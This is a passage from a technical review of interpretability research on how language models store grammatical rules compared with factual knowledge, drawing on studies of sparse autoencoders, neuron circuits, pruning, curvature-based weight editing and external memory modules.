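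The features were at least easier to understand. Machine learning researchers gave the features that mattered most for agreement an interpretability score of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the corresponding coordinates. Some features detected the subject's number, some marked the start of a phrase that separates subject and verb, and others made a singular or plural verb more likely.

### Grammatical features shared across languages

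Brinkmann and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and another on Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained classifiers to detect concepts such as plural number, past tense and masculine gender in each language, then picked the 32 features that most influenced each classifier's output. These sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

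Since 32 is a fixed cut-off, removing features is more informative. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the classifiers' accuracy in Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the quarter of those features that were influential in the most languages lowered it to 64%. So a few widely shared features account for most of what the classifiers detect.

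These losses are in the classifiers' accuracy. To test Llama's own grammar, Brinkmann and colleagues changed one feature at a time while the model translated sentences. Changing one feature was often enough to switch a translation from present to past, say, or from feminine to masculine, though for some concepts it usually wasn't. The changes rarely affected other grammatical concepts, but they often required activations outside the normal range, and some produced nonsense. The researchers also noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had no similar effect on the text the model wrote.

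Concepts also shared features, with an average overlap of 13.9%. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of theirs, which makes sense for languages in which one ending or pronoun expresses both. Because of this overlap, adding up the features for each concept would overstate the total for grammar.

### Directions and features for facts

As with probes, counting directions tends to make facts look more dispersed than grammatical number, because a factual relation has many more possible answers. A model probably needs more than two dimensions to encode 200 capital cities reliably. Two would be enough in principle, with the capitals placed around a circle, but neighbouring capitals would be only 1.8 degrees apart, and a little interference would make the model mistake one for another.

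Facts can still have simple linear structure. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that for some relations, a single linear map approximates how a model gets from its vector for the subject to the answer. For capital cities, the same map would take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. For many other relations, a linear map worked poorly even though the model answered correctly. Where the map works, one matrix describes the whole relation, but that matrix may use hundreds of directions, so it is not equivalent to a single direction for plural.

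*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examines one factual answer in more detail. Arora, Wu and colleagues asked a conversational version of Llama 3.1 8B to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, for Dallas, Texas, the idea of a state, the idea of a capital, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used learned features to find the same six categories in another model.

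Changing the activations of any group except the one for states changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal activation could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

That neuron influences the kind of answer the model gives, so it seems tied to the relation rather than to any one fact. The others are often broad as well. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The automatic descriptions may be wrong, but we would expect this pattern under superposition, where only a combination of neurons is specific to the fact. Nanda and colleagues suspected something similar when they couldn't reduce the lookup of athletes'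 sports to a few neurons.

### Has anyone compared grammar and facts directly?

In an early comparison, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect over a hundred linguistic and factual features in seven language models. Each classifier could use only a few neurons. A single specialised neuron was enough for some features, while others needed a combination. The pattern also varied with the layer and the size of the model, so the study gives little support to a general rule that grammar takes more neurons than facts, or the reverse.

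No study appears to have counted the learned features behind grammar and facts in the same dictionary. The two experiments by Arora, Wu and colleagues come closest to a comparison under one method, though with MLP neurons instead of learned features. They arrived at similar numbers, about 200 for agreement and 257 for the capital of Texas, but the procedures differed in nearly every respect that affects a count:

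| | Agreement | Capital of Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | base model | trained for conversation |
| Output that the scores explain | right verb form minus wrong one | total of the five highest logits |
| Prompts used to choose neurons | 300 pairs per sentence structure | one question |
| Rule for keeping a neuron | top-ranked, until the circuit works | score at least 0.5% of the output |

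Unlike the agreement score, the capital score also reflects whether the model predicts a city at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand from the factual circuits. A matched test would use pairs for both tasks, such as Texas and California for capitals, and add neurons or features until each circuit preserved the same share of performance.

### How much does a learned direction prove?

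Distributed alignment search looks for any direction that changes the output, so it can succeed by using a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* For example, suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, but any positive value would make the model produce a plural verb.

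The search might then learn the direction a = (1, 1)/√2. Take (1, 0) from a plural sentence as s and (−1, 0) from a singular one as b. The difference between them along a is √2, so the intervention adds √2 × a, or (1, 1), to b. The result is (0, 1), and the model now chooses a plural verb. This change comes entirely from the second coordinate, which never tracks number. The first coordinate does track number but has no effect on the verb, so the experiment only seems to have found the direction that controls agreement.

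The transfer between constructions that Boguraev and colleagues found is evidence that the model marks them in a similar way, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether a sentence can end. Hao and Linzen's result is less exposed to this problem. They trained their classifiers to recognise the subject's number without rewarding them for changing the verb, so the classifiers were unlikely to include an idle pathway. One could check either result by splitting the learned direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and testing whether the first part varies in ordinary sentences.

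Sparse autoencoders have different weaknesses. Suitably constrained random dictionaries have matched trained ones on several tests of interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. On artificial data with known true features, autoencoders can also reconstruct the activations well while missing many of those features. A result that needs only a few features is therefore more convincing if a random dictionary of the same size needs many more. Marks and colleagues compared their features with ordinary coordinates, which is a weaker control.

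The count also depends on the dictionary's size. A small dictionary might have one feature for plural nouns, while a larger one splits it into plural animals, plural occupations and so on. Each sentence might still activate only one of these, but the rule as a whole would seem to use dozens. A larger dictionary may also have a feature for the plural word "dogs", so that the general plural feature doesn't activate on that word. Marks and colleagues used 64 features per coordinate and Brinkmann and colleagues used eight, so the two studies' counts can't be compared directly.

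Even a single shared dictionary could represent grammar more compactly than facts. An autoencoder lowers its training penalty most by giving features to patterns that occur often. Nearly every English sentence has a singular or plural noun, but an obscure capital might appear only a few times in the 250 million tokens that Brinkmann and colleagues used for training. The dictionary might then have a feature for plural but none for that capital. It would have to represent the capital with several general features or leave it in the error term, even if the model itself stored the fact as compactly as it stored plural.

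## What could explain a difference, and what would it say about storage?

Neuron counts depend so heavily on the method that they can't show by themselves why grammar and facts might differ. But the possible explanations for a difference also predict how much text a model needs to learn each kind of knowledge, how large it has to be, and which abilities it loses when damaged. Researchers have measured all three, though much more often for facts than for grammar.

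### Reuse, capacity and division of labour

Nearly every English sentence has a verb that agrees with its subject, so training keeps adjusting the weights behind agreement. An obscure capital may appear only a few times in the training text. If each example slightly strengthens whichever components helped with it, many components could come to support agreement redundantly, while only a few support the capital. If this reuse explanation is right, frequency matters more than whether the knowledge is grammatical. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France should be more robust than knowing an obscure capital, and a rare construction should behave more like an obscure fact. The implications for neuron counts are less clear, because more training can also make a mechanism more compact. In Pythia-1B, agreement came to depend on fewer neurons as training went on.

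Facts are also arbitrary. A model that knows France's capital can't work out Australia's from it, so each fact needs some storage of its own. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used artificial facts to estimate that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

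A rule takes far less capacity to store. If a language has 10,000 noun forms and 5,000 verb forms, recording separately whether each of the 50 million pairs agrees would take 50 million bits. Marking every form as singular or plural takes only 15,000 bits, plus whatever capacity the model needs to compare the two marks. The capacity explanation therefore predicts that facts take up more of a model in total, and that a model should lose facts before grammar when it is shrunk.

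It doesn't follow that each fact has its own neurons. Choosing among 200 capitals takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, which is about four parameters at two bits per parameter. One MLP neuron in the smaller BERT has 1,536 weights, enough for about 400 such choices. This estimate leaves out the parameters needed to recognise the country, but a model close to its capacity still couldn't reserve a neuron for each capital. It would have to spread facts over shared neurons, as in superposition. A model with spare capacity could use its neurons less efficiently.

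The third possibility is that grammar relies more on attention, and less on MLPs, than factual recall does. Attention carries the subject's number to the verb, largely through a single head in Pythia-1B. Juneja and Agarwal's study missed this because it scored only MLP neurons. Grammar could therefore get low MLP scores without being dispersed. But factual recall also uses attention, so the difference would be one of degree.

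### How much text and how large a model?

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Twelve were trained on 1 million to 1 billion words each, and the standard version was trained on about 30 billion.

The models made nearly all of their improvement on BLiMP's agreement tests between 1 million and 10 million words of training data. With 100 million words, their overall BLiMP score was within nine percentage points of human accuracy, and the remaining data added only six points. The models learned facts later. Most scores on LAMA, a collection of more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, grew fastest after 100 million words, and many were still rising at 30 billion.

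Models do not learn all of grammar early. Performance on filler-gap dependencies and island effects improved more slowly than on agreement, and even the standard RoBERTa never properly learned BLiMP's rules for quantifiers, such as the one against "Nobody ate at least two cookies". *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that RoBERTa began to favour generalisations based on linguistic features only after between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training data, long after it could represent those features.

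These learning curves fit both the reuse and the capacity explanations, but they provide little evidence about storage. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may need a lot of text just to be exposed to the relevant facts. If a fact appears once in every 100 million words on average, a sample of 10 million words has about a 10% chance of including it. The tests also differ in difficulty, since a model can score well on BLiMP with a half-learned rule but may never rank a half-learned fact first.

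Model size is a better test of the capacity explanation because it changes how much a model can store without changing how often a fact appears in the training text. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) gives average grammar scores for 19 models. The smallest, with 135 million parameters, scored 0.79, and Qwen2.5-7B, about 50 times larger, scored 0.82. Several models in between did worse than the smallest. The gap between the same two models was much wider on tests of word and sentence meaning, where they scored 0.41 and 0.77. The comparison is rough because the models' training data also differed, but grammar seems to need little storage capacity.

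Small-data experiments also hint that the distinction between individual items and general rules matters more than the one between facts and grammar. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) tested transformers whose memory of earlier words fades. The fading raised BLiMP accuracy by 1.04 percentage points after training on 10 million words and by 2.30 points after 100 million. Accuracy on irregular forms didn't change. The researchers had expected this because those sentences test knowledge of particular words, not relations between words. The comparison didn't include facts, which should behave like irregular forms if the distinction between items and rules is the more important one.

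### What does pruning damage first?

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make it cheaper to run. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Their main method chooses weights whose removal changes each layer's output as little as possible. They then asked how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value:

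| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 30% to 40% |
| Answering with a relevant passage supplied | 50% to 60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning to classify from examples in the prompt | 60% |

Facts were the most fragile, and the pattern was similar when Jin and colleagues compared separately trained models of different sizes, which supports the capacity explanation. But they didn't test grammar. Answering questions about a passage requires some understanding of it, but a model can often find a name in the passage without tracking whether every subject is singular or plural.

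*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that in a study called LLM-KICK, models also got significantly worse at knowledge-intensive tasks after losing just 25% to 30% of their weights, while perplexity hardly rose. Serious damage to grammar would probably raise perplexity, because grammar affects nearly every word. But perplexity averages over all words, so a few more agreement errors could leave it almost unchanged, just as missing facts do.

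Grammar isn't always robust either. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* disrupted 1% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by the statistical property described earlier. It disrupted them only when their input to the non-linear function was negative. Errors on BLiMP rose most when the disrupted neurons were in the early layers, especially for agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply). Disrupting more layers increased the errors.

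*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) removed whole layers one at a time. This tended to hurt performance more on sentences with one clause inside another than on sentences that join clauses with a word like "and". In four of six models, accuracy dropped noticeably when the removed layer came from a stage where the model's representations were especially complex.

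Grammar may therefore survive random or general-purpose pruning but not damage aimed at the right neurons. This would be expected if grammar depended on a small set of important neurons that pruning methods usually keep. Redundancy would also protect grammar against general pruning, but it would make targeted damage harder.

### Weights that many texts share

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated weights by how widely a model uses them. They measured this by curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights move in a particular direction, averaged over a large sample of text.

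Averaging curvature across texts makes shared directions stand out. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest. Its average is 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. A direction can therefore be crucial for one memorised passage and still look unimportant in the average.

To apply this to a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues write it as a sum of simple pieces:

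W = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each piece reads the input along vⱼ and writes to the output along uᵢ, with strength cᵢⱼ. Its approximate curvature is λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ is the average squared size of the inputs along vⱼ and λᵢ is the average squared gradient along uᵢ. The method keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total curvature, and discards the rest.

They did this in three of the 32 MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, having searched for the settings that best removed memorised text:

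| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering with a source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Answering from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Maths that relies on arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3% to 16% |

Facts ranked between general skills and memorised text in how well they survived, and some survived much better than others. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. The result still supports the reuse explanation, because these are all facts and frequency is the only obvious difference between them.

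In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern. They gave 31 models false statements, for example about capitals, and checked whether the models kept to the answers they had memorised. Models generally did so more often for frequently mentioned entities, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Changing the phrasing of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, so the strength of a stored fact is hard to judge from one prompt.

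The arithmetic result is hard to reconcile with a simple contrast between rules and facts. Addition is a rule, yet the edit impaired it more than factual recall. In one problem, the edited model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original and then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or may do precise calculations in directions that few other tasks use. If grammar is robust, it is more likely because almost all text uses it than because it consists of rules.

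Merullo and colleagues don't report grammar benchmark results for the edited model. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, and its sample outputs didn't show the dropped function words that can appear after some other kinds of compression. But the edit changed only layers 23 to 25, and in the experiment on negative pre-activations, grammar depended most on early layers, so grammar could have survived because the edit didn't touch the relevant neurons.

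*Beyond Variance* (2026) did test both kinds of knowledge, using different ways to compress a model:

| How the method chooses directions to keep | BLiMP | Multilingual facts |
|---|---|---|
| Most variance | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| Variance weighted by gradients | 82.8% | 44.8% |
| Fuller measure of effect on predictions | 83.1% | 48.7% |

Switching from the first method to the third raised the score by 0.8 points on BLiMP and 7.5 points on facts. The difference remains after allowing for guessing on BLiMP, where the gain is about 2% of the third method's score above chance, compared with about 15% of its score on facts. The paper concludes that grammar occupies high-variance directions, while facts occupy low-variance directions that still strongly affect predictions.

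That conclusion fits the reuse explanation, because a direction that is active in almost every sentence will usually have a higher variance than one that matters only in sentences about Canberra. We can't infer from it how many neurons either kind of knowledge uses, since a direction can involve one neuron or a whole layer.

### Giving a model somewhere else to keep facts

Another way to study storage is to supply facts from outside during training and see what the model still learns. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) trained models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. The basic comparison was between models trained with and without help from a second network, which read a paraphrase of the complete text. The paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the wording, so it revealed the missing facts without making the grammar easy to copy. After training,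 the researchers replaced the connection to the second network with a linear layer and tested the language model alone.

For models with 98 million parameters, the results were:

| Test | Trained without paraphrases | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Facts from a set of reading questions | 32.1 | 15.8 |
| BLiMP | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| Recovering sentence structure with a probe | 78.1 | 80.2 |
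| Completing long passages | 46.0 | 37.5 |

The model lost a large share of its factual knowledge and no measurable grammar. Samuel and colleagues argue that it used the freed parameters for syntax, but the BLiMP evidence is thin. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and in the smallest model it fell by 0.1. When they made a quarter or half of the paraphrases irrelevant, BLiMP accuracy fell slightly below that of the model trained without paraphrases. Results on the two probes of sentence structure improved more consistently. The experiment shows that a small model can learn grammar while learning far fewer facts, but it doesn't show that the two compete for space.

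Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built a separate memory into the model itself. Their module, called Engram, comes partly from the AI company DeepSeek. At each token, it works as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and uses a fixed formula to convert each sequence into row numbers in a large table.
2. It reads the learned vectors in those rows.
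3. It multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the vectors fit the current residual stream.
4. It adds the output to the residual stream, after a small step that also mixes in results from a few earlier tokens.

When Cheng and colleagues switched the memory off in a trained model, it kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They caution that the rest of the model had learned to work with the memory, so removing it could hurt performance beyond the loss of what it stored. They therefore focused on these two groups of tasks, where the results were clearest.

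This ablation didn't test grammar, and the memory doesn't hold only facts. Its gate opened strongly after names such as "Alexander the Great", but also after stock phrases such as "By the way". It might hold some local grammar too. The table could easily store that "those" goes with "horses", because the words are adjacent. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the last three words before the verb are "to the cabinet" whether the subject is "key" or "keys", so the lookup there returns the same result for both. Information about the subject's number has to come from elsewhere, mainly through attention. The division-of-labour explanation therefore predicts that switching off Engram would harm agreement between neighbouring words more than agreement at a distance. Running BLiMP on the model with and without its memory would test this.

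Engram also suggests that facts depend on several layers partly because ordinary transformers have no lookup table. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example of a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, the model's internal vector first represents the country, then a royal title, and only by layer 6 the particular person. In a model with Engram's lookup table, vectors at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a comparable model without it. If the lack of a lookup table is part of the reason, the number of layers behind a fact may reflect the architecture more than the nature of factual knowledge.

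### Why fragile doesn't mean localised

How easily knowledge is disrupted depends on how much more probability the model gives the right answer than the wrong ones, as well as on how many neurons store that knowledge. So if facts break more easily than grammar, they are not necessarily stored in fewer neurons.

Suppose the logit for the right answer to a factual question is 1 higher than that of its closest rival, and 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.001 to that lead. Suppose also that the lead for a grammatical choice is 5 and comes from a single neuron. If pruning elsewhere in the model randomly shifts each lead by up to 2, it can reverse the factual answer but not the grammatical one. The fact is then more fragile than the rule, even though it is more dispersed. Only damage to that single neuron would reveal how much the rule depends on it.

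Duplication can mislead in the same way, since a rule with a complete copy in each of two neurons would look robust to pruning.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that at least some of the facts that pruned models seem to lose are only weakened. In many cases, a pruned model could no longer produce an answer that the original model knew, but could still pick it from a list. The signal for the fact was too weak to rank it above every possible answer, but strong enough to rank it above a few alternatives. Smaller Qwen models more often failed at both tasks, so some facts may really have been lost.

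This also biases the usual comparison against facts, because BLiMP is a recognition test with two options. A better experiment would offer two options for both kinds of knowledge, such as "Paris" or "Rome" and "is" or "are". It would use factual and grammatical examples for which the intact model's preference was equally strong, then prune the model and compare how much of each kind of knowledge it lost. If the model still lost facts first, a weaker initial signal could not explain the difference.

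### Changing one fact or one rule

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget someone's home address. The address is arbitrary, so removing it needn't change anything else the model knows. But the weights involved probably help to store other facts too. Zeroing a few high-scoring neurons could damage those facts and still leave the model able to retrieve the address in another way.

Removing low-curvature weights, as Merullo and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this problem. Their method needs no list of what to forget, which makes it useful for suppressing memorised text in bulk, but it removes rare knowledge in general and harms arithmetic. They also warn that the memorised text may resurface after further training. The developer would need to check that the address had gone by asking for it in many wordings, including it as an option in multiple-choice questions, and repeating both tests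 after further training. If the model failed only the direct question, it might still store the address in a weaker form.

It may be easier to keep such facts out of the weights from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains a model to retrieve facts from a database while keeping its linguistic knowledge internal. Deleting a fact then means deleting a database entry. *Co-LMLM* (2026) extends the idea with a store that doesn't require facts to follow a fixed format. This approach works only for facts the system has moved to the database, and the model could still have learned some of them from other passages.

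How to change a model's grammar depends on whether the target is one word or a general rule. American English prefers "the team is", while British English often allows "the team are". Making a model treat "team" as plural is much like changing one fact. Making every verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject would probably require altering the attention that selects the subject, while leaving alone the neurons that record whether a noun is singular or plural.

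A compact rule might be easier to reach than a scattered one, but harder to change without side effects. The directions for grammatical number that Hao and Linzen found in BERT affect the verb, but the same information could also help the model choose between "this" and "these" or between "it" and "they". Reversing that information everywhere might therefore break several rules at once. Further training might also restore the old rule, because almost any ordinary text contains examples of it. A deleted address is less likely to return if no later text mentions it.
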